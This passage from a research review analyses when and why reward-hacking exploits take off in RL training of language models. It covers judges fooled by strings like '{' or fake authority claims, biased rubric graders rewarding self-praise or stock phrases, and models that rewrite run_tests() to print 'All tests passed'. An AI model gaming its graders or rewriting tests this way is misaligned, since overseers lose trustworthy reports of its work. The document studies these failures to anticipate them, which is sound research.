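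These 12 runs are not fully independent, because they all began from the same three fine-tuned versions of the model. The six two-family runs each began from a different version, which brings the total to nine. Exposure predicted the outcome correctly for all nine versions, propensity for four and the false-positive rate for two. Exposure is still clearly ahead, though the evidence comes from a single small model.

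A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not indicate how easily it could be exploited. Lyu and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B with a specialized judge that other researchers had fine-tuned from it. The specialized judge graded ordinary answers more accurately (97.9% against 93.3%), but it accepted "{" as correct on 63% of problems, against 13% for the original. On hard problems, the model being trained learned to exploit the specialized judge in all three runs and the original in only one.

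The false-positive rate is much better at predicting the answer to a looser question, whether a family ever takes off. The AUROC, a common measure of this, is the chance that a randomly chosen family that took off scores higher than one that did not. Over the 24 runs with the original four judges, it was 0.974 for exposure, 0.937 for the false-positive rate and 0.847 for propensity. The false-positive rate does well partly because most families rarely fool most judges and so are easy to rule out, but it does not correctly order the families that do fool the judge.

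We can't determine the growth rule from any of this. The families would appear in the same order whether the wait was proportional to 1/exposure or to the square root of 1/exposure, so only the timing can distinguish the rules.

### How many rewards it takes

Across the 12 first onsets, the slope of log onset step on log exposure was −1.03, so doubling a family's exposure roughly halved its delay. Lyu and colleagues suggest that an exploit takes off after being rewarded a roughly fixed number of times. If that number is R and the exploit is rewarded at its initial rate x, the delay is R/x. In the main runs, families had between 234 and 804 rewarded responses before onset.

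The rate rises above x because each reward makes the exploit a little more common. Averaged over the wait, the 12 winners collected rewards at 1.2 to 2.6 times their exposure. The count of 234 to 804 is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a roughly constant count is compatible with more than one growth rule. Under the replicator equation, an exploit with a given payoff would collect about the same number of rewards on its way up however rare it was at the start, since with exponential growth nearly all of the rewards come in the last few steps.

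The slope is more informative. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges accepted about a fifth of all answers early in training, most of them honest attempts. GRPO should therefore roughly follow the plain gradient rule, as in the coding example with a 20% success rate. That rule predicts a slope of −1, while a square-root rule predicts −0.5. Lyu and colleagues also calculated the replicator's waiting time for each family. Its rank correlation with the onset step was 0.73, while exposure's was −0.84. That difference is small with only 14 onsets to compare (two runs had a second onset).

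The forest stories, where the delay looked more like 1/√p, don't necessarily contradict this, because little besides the hidden word made their rewards vary.

No family with an exposure below 1.92 took off in the main runs. That threshold depends on how long the runs lasted, so exposures below it are not necessarily safe. By Lyu and colleagues' fitted line, an exposure of 1 would lead to onset at about step 281, so a run of 300 steps could hardly show onset at any lower exposure. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a similar effect in runs that all contained exploits from the beginning. Correctness fell throughout the recorded period when exploits made up half of the accepted answers at the start, but was still rising at the end when they made up a tenth.

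In the six two-family runs, every onset fell inside its predicted window but came early, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step. Multiplying each run's exposure by its onset step gives between 168 and 200, so the delay again scaled roughly as 1/exposure over a narrow range, with a smaller constant than in the main runs. Competition may explain part of the difference, because each accepted exploit string raises the average that the others have to beat. Exploit strings took up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples in the main runs, which had 14 families, and 3% to 3.8% in the two-family runs.

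### Why exploits took off only on hard problems

The original model solved the hard problems once or twice in eight attempts and the easy ones five to seven times. All 14 onsets in the main runs came on hard problems. Twelve pairs of runs differed only in the difficulty of the problems. In seven of these pairs an exploit took off only on the hard problems, and in none did one take off only on the easy problems. Exposure cannot explain this, since some families on easy problems stayed flat despite exposures of up to 9.4.

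The explanation lies in what a reward is worth. If a judge accepts a fraction q of a group of eight, each accepted answer has an advantage of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

This is the usual √((1 − q)/q), with a factor of 7/8 that appears when the standard deviation is computed with seven in the denominator instead of eight. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted 19% to 23% of answers to hard problems and 61% to 67% of answers to easy ones, so an accepted exploit had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on a hard problem and 0.7 to 0.8 on an easy one. Lyu and colleagues put the ratio of the two advantages at about 2.6.

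The factor of 2.6 covers only accepted exploits, and by itself it seems too small to turn seven takeovers into none. Rejected exploits have the opposite effect, and the average over both is (f − q)/√(q(1 − q)), where f is the false-positive rate. For the authority claim, with f = 0.61, this is about +1.0 on a hard problem with q = 0.21 and about −0.06 on an easy problem with q = 0.64. Training therefore makes the exploit more common on the hard problem and slightly less common on the easy one, however often the model produces it. In the bandit model, the reward gap is negative on easy problems because honest work earns slightly more reward than the exploit.

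Most of this comes from subtracting the group's mean. Bay and Yearick show that dividing by the standard deviation gives a prompt extra weight in proportion to 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is its success rate. This weight is the same at 20% success as at 80%, so it does little to separate the hard problems from the easy ones. Lyu and colleagues calculate that without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, an accepted exploit would still have an advantage of 0.77 to 0.81 on hard problems and 0.33 to 0.39 on easy ones.

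They also tried multiplying this average advantage by the propensity q, measured on the model's outputs before training. Up to a constant, the product is the plain rule's prediction of how fast a rare exploit starts to rise. It ranked all 18 winners first, as exposure did, and raised the AUROC from 0.974 to 0.993. Nearly all of the gain came from the easy problems, where the product gives low scores to the flat families that exposure ranks too high. On hard problems, the two AUROCs were almost equal, at 0.988 and 0.984.

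The conclusion about difficulty is limited because the hard and easy problems also came from different mixtures of sources, and because the advantage does not keep growing as problems get harder. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports that on extremely difficult prompts, group-based estimates put the advantage of a correct answer far below its true value.

Difficulty can also raise a model's propensity to cheat. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models, without training them, on games such as Wordle and the Tower of Hanoi, each with a deliberate loophole. For most models and games, the model cheated more often when the game was harder. In a real training run, a hard problem would probably both prompt more attempts to cheat and make each successful attempt count for more.

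The value of honest work can also change during a run. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on arithmetic with a grader that accepted any answer containing a chosen three-token phrase. Accuracy collapsed when the phrase was common at the start and tended to appear in wrong answers. Rare phrases of this kind became rarer still and did no damage, even though the grader always rewarded them. The task was tuned so that honest training would raise the success rate from about 20% to 90%. An exploit's advantage shrinks as q rises, so the rare phrases probably lost their advantage before they could spread. A low starting rate can therefore prevent such an exploit from ever spreading, whereas the simple models predict only a longer delay.

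### The first to take off is not always the last

In the worked example, the authority claim took off at step 50. The empty proof followed at step 70, and by step 300 it had replaced the authority claim entirely. The same kind of reversal happened in both "{" runs. Altogether, six runs had a second onset, and in each the later family had the higher false-positive rate.

The changing group average explains why. It started at about 0.21, and both families scored well above it, so the more common one earned more rewards and spread first. Once authority claims filled most of a group, the average approached their acceptance rate of 0.61. Another authority claim then had no advantage on average, while an empty proof, accepted at a rate of 0.90, still had an advantage of about 0.6. An exploit with a rate below 0.61 would have had a negative advantage. This fits the last two runs in the table, where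 the judge accepted the winner on 90% of problems and its rival on only 30%, and no second takeover occurred.

Biologists call a similar process clonal interference. Without sexual reproduction, beneficial mutations that arise in different individuals cannot combine in one descendant, so their lineages compete. A lineage that is spreading well may lose to a fitter one that started later. *Whole Genome, Whole Population Sequencing Reveals That Loss of Signaling Networks* tracked mutations through three evolution experiments. Of the mutations it identified, 74 (63%) peaked and then declined, and 42 of those had died out by the end.

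These reversals contradict a two-armed bandit model, in which an exploit that starts to rise keeps rising until it dominates. With three or more arms, however, even the replicator equation predicts that an arm with a higher reward will eventually overtake the one that rose first, as long as the model still samples it.

The timing fits less well. If honest answers, authority claims and empty proofs are treated as three independent arms with the starting rates from the worked example, a rough integration of the plain rule keeps empty proofs at around 1% to 2% of outputs long after authority claims take over. Their onset would come after the 300 steps, but in the real run it came 20 steps after the onset of authority claims. Authority claims and empty proofs may not be independent. Both strings assert in similar words that the answer is correct, so rewarding one may also have made the other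 more likely.

Chance also matters a good deal. In the other run with the same judge and the same two families, the empty proof started at a higher rate (0.59% instead of 0.39%) but vanished from the outputs early, and the model kept using the authority claim to the end. The two "{" runs had similar starting rates, but the gap between the first and second onsets was 10 steps in one and 130 in the other. Exposure at the start is therefore a poor predictor of which exploit a model will use at the end of a run.

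### Blocking one family before training

If exposure determines which exploit comes first, removing that exploit should put the one with the next-highest exposure first. Lyu and colleagues repeated four of the main runs with a rule that rejected one exploit family from the first step, as a developer might do after auditing the judge. They chose runs in which exposure and the false-positive rate would predict different winners after the change, and recorded their predictions beforehand.

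In two runs they blocked the family with the highest false-positive rate. This did not change the winner, because that family had not been the first to take off. In the other two they blocked the original winner. In one of these, the family with the next-highest exposure won, as predicted. In the other, exposure predicted that the fake system notice would win, but it stayed flat and the authority claim won from third place. The judge accepted the fake notice on 30% of problems but also accepted 26% of the model's answers overall, so an extra fake notice brought almost no advantage. Exposure does not account for this because it leaves out the group average. The expected-advantage score was also wrong about the winner, ranking the authority claim second, behind the empty proof.

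Exposure thus predicted three of the four winners, while the false-positive rate predicted none. More important in practice, blocking the original winner postponed the first onset by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other. A developer who fixes only the most dangerous loophole in such a judge gains little time, because others are nearly as exposed. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports a related result, in which training with a penalty that caught only some kinds of exploit led the model to the kinds the penalty could not detect.

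### Where the first exploits come from

The three control runs, which had no exploit strings in their fine-tuning data, showed no onset in 300 steps. In a fourth unseeded run, against the specialized judge, the model produced five exploit responses in 76,800 rollouts. Even with a judge that accepted every exploit, the natural rate of 19 in 174,760 would give an exposure of less than 0.03. Extrapolating the fitted line to such a rate gives an onset around step 11,000, far outside the range of the data.

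Exploits of judges can also appear without deliberate seeding. *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of grader errors by Gupta and Joshi (2026), describes several. In one experiment, "Thought process:" came to make up 94% of a model's outputs. In another, training on mathematics problems collapsed in five of ten runs, mostly into empty answers, and settled there within about 170 steps. The ten runs differed only in their random seed, which again suggests that luck decides whether a rare exploit starts to spread in time. Lyu and colleagues' propensities are specific to one 1.5-billion-parameter model, and their detectors cover only 14 known families. A larger model might find an exploit that no one has listed, and no one could calculate that exploit's exposure in advance.

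Fine-tuning data can also introduce exploits by accident. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle with two program files, one for the solution and one for the test. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the test so that it always passed. For fine-tuning, they collected about 16,000 worked solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept those that passed the test. About 1.2% of those kept had passed because o4-mini cheated, which it sometimes did when it could not find a solution.

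Of eight models trained by reinforcement learning alone, two learned to cheat. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the other six on the o4-mini solutions and trained them again. All six started with a cheating rate close to zero, but Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B began to cheat within 100 steps and peaked at 80% to 90% of rollouts. When the experimenters removed the cheating examples before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B, its cheating rate stayed near zero. So a little over 1% contamination was enough to make some models cheat often, but Llama-3.1-8B hardly cheated and several smaller models did so only occasionally.

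The fine-tuning also affected which exploit spread. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been fine-tuned on examples of o4-mini cheating, rewrote the test in nearly every case. Qwen2.5-3B, which had learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, changed the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. This difference would be expected if exposure matters, since both exploits earn the full reward and the one a model already produces more often has a head start.

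Khalifa and colleagues also varied the share of cheating examples in a fixed fine-tuning set of 2,000, using 5%, 10% or 20%. The model with 5% was the slowest to start cheating in all three cases they tried, which fits the exposure account. The final rates fit it less well. A lower starting rate should only delay a takeover, and for Llama-3.2-3B it did, with all three versions reaching about 80%. But Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with 5% cheating examples and at roughly 45% to 52% with 10% or 20%, although it had reached about 60% without any fine-tuning. One possible reason is that the other 95% of the examples taught it to solve the puzzles, so cheating increased its reward by less.

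## A biased grader: exploits that travel with good work and earn partial reward

The exploit strings in the previous section contained no attempt at the task, and a judge either accepted or rejected them. Many graders instead score answers on a scale, and their flaws can raise an answer's score whether it is otherwise good or bad. For example, a model might learn to end a sound medical answer with praise for that answer.

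Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to study this case. One grader scores each response against a rubric, which is a list of things a good answer should do. A second grader looks for a single planted feature. The training reward is

clean score + α × b,

where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 otherwise, and α is the size of the bonus, 0.5 in the main runs. The clean score serves as the gold reward and the sum as the proxy reward.

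The experimenters trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with GRPO on two sets of prompts: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which asks medical questions. On each set they planted four biases, one per run. The lexical bias rewarded particular wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and a closing with "feel free" on HealthBench. The tone bias rewarded blessings and reassuring closings, the self-praise bias rewarded claims that the answer was good, and the format bias rewarded a fixed three-part layout. The model learned to exploit six of the eight biases across the two sets, all except tone on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench.

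Wang and colleagues dated each onset by when two signals crossed their thresholds together: the average gap between proxy and clean reward, and the share of top-scoring responses that contained the feature. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds, took the most frequent result as the onset, and reported the range of results as an interval. With a bonus of 0.5, the average gap reaches the thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 when 16% to 24% of responses earn the bonus, so these onsets come later in an exploit's rise than Lyu and colleagues' five-point increase.

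| Prompts | Bias | Onset (interval) | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 (68–79) | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 (91–95) | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 (115–161) | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 (301–443) | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 0.53 |

The same bonus thus took from 68 to 478 steps to produce an onset. Wang and colleagues attribute the differences to how strongly each feature was associated with good work early in training. The odds ratio measures this association over the first 60 steps. It divides the odds that a successful response (one with a clean score above 0.5) contains the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio of 1 means no association, and a ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in unsuccessful responses.

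### Genetic hitchhiking

An exploit that tends to appear in good answers could spread by hitchhiking, as "iron" seemed to do in the "Tuesday" stories. Maynard Smith and Haigh (1974), in *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene*, consider a favorable mutation B that arises once, on a chromosome that happens to carry a neutral variant, a, of a neighboring gene. As B spreads, a spreads with it, and the alternative variant, A, can survive only by recombination, the reshuffling that puts B and A on the same chromosome. If recombination between the two genes occurs at rate c, B has a selective advantage s and B starts at frequency p₀, the sweep reduces A to a fraction of about

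(c/s) ln(1/p₀)

of its former frequency, as long as that fraction is small. In a population of a million with s = 1%, a recombination rate of 1 in 10,000 leaves A at 13% of its former frequency, while a rate of 5 in 10,000 leaves it at half. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, summarizes the condition as a ratio of recombination to selection well below 1.

A language model has no chromosomes, but its habits can link features in a similar way. Suppose that its careful medical answers tend to end with "feel free to ask" and its careless ones do not. Training that rewards careful answers will then make the phrase more common, even if no grader cares about it. Under the replicator equation, a feature with rate p grows at

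dp/dt = (α + Δ) p(1 − p),

where Δ is the average clean score of responses with the feature minus that of responses without it. If α is zero and Δ is positive, the feature still spreads. The counterpart of recombination is the model's ability to write a careful answer without the phrase. Once it does so often, Δ falls to zero and the lift ends.

A small lift like this can make an exploit spread much sooner. If hitchhiking takes the phrase from 1% to 3% of responses before a biased grader begins to reward it, the time it then needs to reach 50% under the plain gradient falls from 54/D to about 20/D. The reward might begin late like this when a developer changes graders, or when a grader's bias affects only answers that are already good.

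In CHERRL, however, the bonus applied from the first step, so any boost an exploit got from appearing in good answers acted alongside it. That boost was probably small, because only two of the six odds ratios exceed 1, and neither by much. The opposite effect is clearer, with a feature held back because it tends to appear in poor answers. Self-praise had by far the lowest odds ratios, and it also did the most harm. On IFBench, a test of instruction following, the model trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7, against 33.3 for a model trained without any bonus and 31.7 for the untrained model. With the bonus for either of the other two exploits on VerInstruct, the model scored 27.3. Counting how often "feel free" appeared in the bonus-free runs as training went on could also show hitchhiking directly, but Wang and colleagues report only benchmark scores for those runs.

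### Association or starting rate

Within each set of prompts, the order of the odds ratios matches the order of the onsets exactly. Across all six runs the rank correlation is −0.83, and a random ordering would do at least as well about 3% of the time. This correlation is suggestive, but much of it comes from self-praise, which was last on both sets of prompts. The other four odds ratios lie between 0.86 and 1.09, and the measurement is too imprecise to rank them with confidence. For example, the format run's ratio is 0.86 over the first 60 steps but 1.01 over the first 30.

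Wang and colleagues also repeated two of the settings, format on VerInstruct and lexical on HealthBench, with bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0. Their figures do not support their conclusion that lower odds ratios went with later onsets at every bonus size. With a bonus of 0.3, format had the higher odds ratio (0.88 against 0.79) but a much later onset (step 316 against step 133). With a bonus of 1.0, format again had the higher odds ratio (0.95 against 0.87) and the later onset (step 262 against step 70). Only the original bonus of 0.5 gives the expected order, and even that reverses if the odds ratios come from the first 30 steps.

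Even where the order is right, the association looks too weak to produce such long delays. An odds ratio of 0.53 means that self-praise lowered the chance of success by at most 16 percentage points, whatever the overall success rate. If a success is worth a full point and a failure nothing, Δ is no lower than −0.16, and the total reward gap falls from 0.5 to no less than 0.34. Under the replicator equation or the plain gradient, a gap of 0.34 would make the delay about one and a half times as long, but self-praise took nearly seven times as long as tone on HealthBench and four times as long as the lexical bias on VerInstruct.

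Differences in starting rate could easily be that large. If self-praise were about five times rarer than a polite closing, that would explain most of the remaining gap under the plain gradient. It seems likely to be rarer, since chatbots often invite further questions and seldom praise their own answers. Wang and colleagues suggest that rarity explains why no exploit appeared in two settings. Rarity might also explain the results in all eight settings, with the odds ratio as a secondary influence, and Lyu and colleagues' results on exposure make this the natural first guess. The paper gives no starting rates for the features and no odds ratios for the two failures, so readers can't check this explanation. Counting each feature in a few thousand responses from the untrained model would be enough to test it.

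### Sharp rises and one slow one

In five of the six runs, the exploit's prevalence rose by at least 40 percentage points in the 100 steps after onset. The "feel free" closing on HealthBench reached 20% at step 93 and 60% by step 111. The replicator equation can produce such a short rise after such a long wait only if the phrase starts in about 0.002% of responses, which is implausibly low for a stock phrase. Under the two gradient rules, its starting rate would be about 1% to 2%.

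The exception was the format bias on VerInstruct, which took 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. Wang and colleagues report intervals as well as single steps because some exploits emerge gradually, and these have wider intervals. The format interval spans 142 steps and the VerInstruct lexical interval 46, while the other four span between 4 and 14. For a gradual exploit, the onset step depends more on the choice of threshold than on any property of the run. The researchers asked AI coding agents to find the onsets from training logs that did not show the clean scores. For the format run, one Claude model answered step 121 and another step 437.

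Changing the size of the bonus had different effects on the two repeated settings.

| Run | Bonus | Steps to 20% | Further steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench lexical | 0.3 | 139 | 29 (to 60%) |
| HealthBench lexical | 0.5 | 93 | 18 (to 60%) |
| HealthBench lexical | 1.0 | 80 | 20 (to 60%) |
| VerInstruct format | 0.3 | 171 | 140 (to 30%) |
| VerInstruct format | 0.5 | 171 | 140 (to 30%) |
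| VerInstruct format | 1.0 | 169 | 143 (to 30%) |

(These times are a better guide than the onsets, which depend on the bonus by definition. If the thresholds stayed the same, a reward gap of 0.08 requires the exploit in 27% of responses when the bonus is 0.3, but in only 8% when it is 1.0.)

For the lexical bias, a larger bonus shortened the wait, but by much less than in proportion. The bonus grew by a factor of 3.3 and the wait shrank by a factor of 1.7. Group normalization can produce this. GRPO normalizes the sum of the two reward components, as *GDPO* (2026) points out, and because the clean score varies as well, the size of the bonus cancels only in part. If σ is the standard deviation of the clean score within a group and the two components are independent, the normalized gap is

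α/√(σ² + α²p(1 − p)).

While the exploit is rare, this is about α/σ and grows with the bonus. As the exploit spreads, the bonus accounts for more of the variation, and its size matters less. The lexical results roughly fit this pattern, since raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 saved 46 steps, while raising it from 0.5 to 1.0 saved only 13.

The format results are harder to explain this way, because the size of the bonus made almost no difference at any stage. The normalized gap at p = 20% would differ by no more than 5% between bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 only if σ were about 0.04 or less. Clean scores within a group would then have to be nearly identical, which is rare when a grader checks several criteria.

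Wang and colleagues propose that the format is hard to write. They told the untrained Qwen3-4B what each bias rewarded and counted how often it complied in 300 trials. It complied with the lexical bias every time, tone in 98.7% of trials, self-praise in 95% and the format in only 66%. This supports their account, but a one-in-three failure rate is small compared with the difference in growth rates. If we fit any of the three growth rules to the prevalence figures, the format spread about 20 to 25 times more slowly than the "feel free" closing. The format's growth also slowed when it should have sped up under those rules. With a bonus of 0.5, it took 53 steps to go from 20% to 25% and 87 to go from 25% to 30%.

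The difficulty of generating the format could still matter in a way that the bandit model leaves out. A bandit player only has to choose an arm more often, but a model that often gets a demanding layout wrong has to learn to produce it correctly as well as try it more often. That takes practice, and a larger bonus will not shorten it much if normalization already sets the size of the updates. Alternatively, many VerInstruct prompts may specify their own structure and leave no room for the rewarded one, so that the exploit ran out of suitable prompts. Measuring the format's prevalence by prompt would help to separate the two explanations.

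### Exploits that look like thorough answers

The planted feature in CHERRL was separate from the rubric, whereas in ordinary rubric training the flaws are in how the grader applies the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using GPT-4o-mini as a weak grader in some runs and GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one in others. The grader decided whether the response met each criterion in the rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. Three stronger models from different companies re-graded the responses but took no part in training.

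Every 25 steps, the experimenters took the criteria that the grader had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three outside models rejected. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. When the experimenters repeated the weak-grader run on medical questions with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share again rose by about 25 points.

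The share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly climbed steadily with no long wait beforehand, and was already more than a third at the first measurement. But this share can rise without any exploit speeding up, because wrong credit makes up more of the new credit as the model runs out of real improvements to make. HealthBench, which the experimenters used as an outside test, provides better evidence of harm. Under the weak grader, the medical model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while under the strong grader it held its gain to the end.

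Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 cases in which a grader wrongly gave credit into three kinds. In 36.0% of them, a criterion asked for several things and the grader accepted a response that supplied only some. In 34.6%, the grader gave credit for something the response had only implied, and in 29.4% it accepted a related idea or a general mention of the topic. These proportions hardly changed during training or between graders, although the weak grader made about seven times as many errors. In Lyu and colleagues' model, one exploit replaced another as the average reward rose. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, no single kind took over, probably because one response can contain all three and earn credit for each.

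Replacing the grader does not fully solve the problem because a rubric can reward the wrong thing even when the grader applies it correctly. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to criteria that a response met by including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Responses to medical questions became 2.8 times as long under the strong grader. Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4% and found the trained model's answers more complete but less accurate, less relevant and far less concise. Each added fact may both improve an answer and raise its score, so it is difficult to say at what step such a model began to exploit its reward.

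### How partial reward turns a jump into a slope

A grader that credits a compound criterion before all its parts are met rewards the model for partial completion. To see how this affects timing, suppose an exploit has four parts, such as the elements of a fabricated study, and each part appears independently in 10% of responses. All four then appear together in 0.01% of responses. Suppose also that the model learns each part separately, by the plain gradient rule.

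If the grader gives a quarter of a point for each part, every part has a reward gap of 0.25 from the start, whether or not the other parts are present. If the grader gives one point for all four parts and nothing otherwise, a part adds reward only when the other three are present, so its reward gap is the product of their probabilities. That product is 0.001 at first and grows as the other parts become more common. Integrating the rule for each scheme gives the times below, in the same units as the table of growth rules.

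| What the grader rewards | Wait until half of responses have all four parts | Climb from 10% to 90% | Climb ÷ wait |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ¼ point for each part | 43 | 87 | 2.0 |
| ¼ point for the first part, ¾ for the other three together | 317 | 35 | 0.11 |
| 1 point for all four together | 1,686 | 32 | 0.02 |

With a reward at every step, the complete exploit begins to spread almost at once and takes twice as long to climb as it took to reach half of all responses. A developer who inspected a few rollouts regularly would see it coming. With all-or-nothing reward, the wait is about 40 times longer and the climb lasts only 2% as long as the wait. (A single indivisible arm that began at 0.01% would wait longer still, about 5,009, because it could not build up its parts in other responses.)

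The middle row has a gap in its partial rewards. The first part spreads early, but that doesn't help the other three appear together, so most of the delay and abruptness return. A gap matters more when the missing parts are rare. If a reward requires m parts at once and each starts at a low rate q, the wait grows roughly as 1/qᵐ.

A similar pattern appears in an experiment on learning to solve a task rather than exploit its grader. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, trained a version of Qwen3-4B to write programs for a puzzle in an invented language. The untrained model solved none of the problems, even with 128 attempts at each. When only programs that passed every test earned a reward, GRPO made no progress. When the reward was the fraction of tests passed, it rose for about 100 steps and then stalled, and fewer than 0.01% of programs passed every test. Presumably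 a program can pass some of the tests without the idea needed to pass them all, so partial reward gave the model little help in finding that idea.

Sun and colleagues then used the partial reward only as a warm-up before switching to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, less than 1% of programs passed every test. Then the rate jumped, and by the end of training the model solved nearly all of the problems. The partial reward had made complete solutions just common enough for training to reinforce them. Partial credit could likewise make an exploit that needs several coordinated steps spread sooner, while leaving its final rise abrupt.

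An unrewarded step on one route to an exploit may not delay it if there are other routes. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, in *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), studied self-copying computer programs that mutate and compete. Populations often evolved complex logic functions by building on simpler ones when selection also favored the simpler ones, but no particular intermediate stage was essential. A family of exploits may likewise include several partial versions that earn some reward. If so, a developer cannot infer from one unrewarded step that the complete exploit will appear late.

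Developers often add partial rewards on purpose. *SETA* (2026), which trains models to carry out tasks in a computer terminal, gives a reward equal to the fraction of unit tests passed, plus 0.2 for passing them all. This raised the share of tasks with useful differences in reward from 49% to 86%. But a model could also learn to cheat one test at a time, because hard-coding the output of a single test earns a fraction of a point, whereas it would earn nothing if every test had to pass.

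## Rewriting the tests: an exploit that fails, fades and returns

In every run discussed so far, an exploit's rate rose, stayed flat, or fell as another exploit replaced it. *When Reward Hacking Rebounds* (Wu and Tang, 2026) describes an exploit that was common at the start of training, almost disappeared, and then became dominant.

Wu and Tang trained two small models, Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode. A response earned 0.5 if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed all of the problem's tests. The model could also replace run_tests(), the function that ran those tests, by defining its own version. No prompt told it to do this. Each GRPO step used 16 prompts with 16 rollouts each, and runs lasted 200 steps. Wu and Tang chose models from late 2024 because later ones had often been through reinforcement learning on gradable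 tasks, and might have learned to cheat there.

Training went through three phases:

- **Steps 0 to 10.** A large fraction of rollouts rewrote the test function from the very first step, but most of these rewrites failed. The model wrote real checks with expected answers, and its own solution did not pass them.
- **Steps 10 to 25.** The model mostly stopped rewriting the tests and tried to solve the problems, with little success.
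- **From about step 25.** Rewriting returned in a different form. The new test function checked nothing and printed a message such as "All tests passed."

The same pattern appeared with all five random seeds for each model. By the end, Phi-4-mini cheated on 99.9% of test problems and Llama on 78.9%. Without access to the test function, they solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of the problems, while copies trained without that access solved 15.2% and 6.8%.

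### Why one arm is not enough

If test rewriting is a single arm with a fixed average reward, its rate can only move in one direction. Under all three growth rules, dp/dt has the same sign as the reward gap D, whatever the value of p. Letting D depend on p does not help either. The direction of change would then be fixed at each value of p, so a rate that passed 20% on the way down could never pass 20% on the way up. (A reward that changes in mid-training could reverse the curve, but here the scoring rules stayed the same throughout.)

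The code suggests that the bandit model is missing a distinction between two kinds of test rewrite. A rewrite with real checks and one that only prints a message both count as "rewriting the tests", but they earn very different rewards. The smallest model that separates them has three arms: a failing rewrite, an honest attempt and a working rewrite.

### A three-arm model

If every response compiles, the 0.5 points for compiling cancel out and only the chance of passing matters. In the model below, failing rewrites never pass, honest attempts pass 15% of the time and working rewrites always pass. The 15% is about what Phi-4-mini reached without access to the tests. The starting rates are guesses: 50% failing rewrites, 49% honest attempts and 1% working rewrites. The 1% is at least plausible, because the copies trained without access cheated on about 2% of test problems when they were given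 access.

Under the plain gradient, an arm with probability w and average reward r has a logit that moves at speed

w(r − R),

where R is the average reward over all three arms. Integrating this numerically gives the following path.

| Time | Failing rewrites | Honest attempts | Working rewrites | All rewrites | Share of rewrites that work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 50% | 49% | 1.0% | 51% | 2% |
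| 20 | 23% | 76% | 1.1% | 24% | 5% |
| 50 | 10% | 88% | 1.3% | 12% | 11% |
| 80 | 7% | 91% | 2.0% | 9% | 21% |
| 100 | 7% | 89% | 3.8% | 11% | 35% |
| 110 | 8% | 85% | 7.2% | 15% | 48% |
| 120 | 10% | 59% | 31% | 41% | 76% |
| 130 | 3% | 10% | 87% | 90% | 96% |

All three phases appear. Failing rewrites are common, so they lose ground quickly even though honest attempts earn only slightly more. Working rewrites earn nearly seven times as much as honest attempts, but they are so rare that their logit hardly moves until about time 80. (Failing rewrites recover briefly near the end because the honest arm, being much larger, loses ground faster.)

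The timing is also about right. Wu and Tang raised the learning rate over the first ten steps, so those steps probably produced about as much learning as five steps at the full rate. If the return at step 25 corresponds to time 110, step 10 corresponds to about time 28, when rewriting has dropped from 51% to 19%. This is a weak test because the starting rates were free parameters, though the match did not require extreme values.

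The size of the dip depends heavily on the growth rule. Under the replicator equation, with the same rewards and starting rates, rewriting dips only from 51% to 46% before it rises again, because a rare arm with a high reward grows exponentially from the start. For rewriting to fall to 10%, working rewrites would have to start below about one in 50 million, and no run of this size would sample one. Barzdukas and colleagues describe the plain softmax gradient as a warped version of the replicator equation, and here the warping produces nearly all of the retreat. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would not remove the retreat. With only two possible rewards, the division multiplies all three logit speeds by the same number, so the arms follow the same path at a different pace.

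Adding one arm to the bandit is therefore enough to make the exploit fade and return, as long as the working variant is present at the start.

### Two tests of the cause

Wu and Tang think the model returned to cheating because honest solutions earned too little reward during the retreat. To test this, they first replaced the medium and hard problems with easy and medium ones. Phi-4-mini then kept solving problems honestly and never relapsed. Llama, which solved fewer of them, still relapsed.

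Easier problems change more than the supply of reward, so in a second, more direct test, Wu and Tang capped the number of correct solutions that could contribute to each update at 50, 40, 30, 20 or 10 out of 256 rollouts. Lower caps shortened the retreat and made the relapse come sooner in both models. This resembles the result of the "silver" experiments, in which the hidden bonus took longest to spread when the model was still improving at the visible task.

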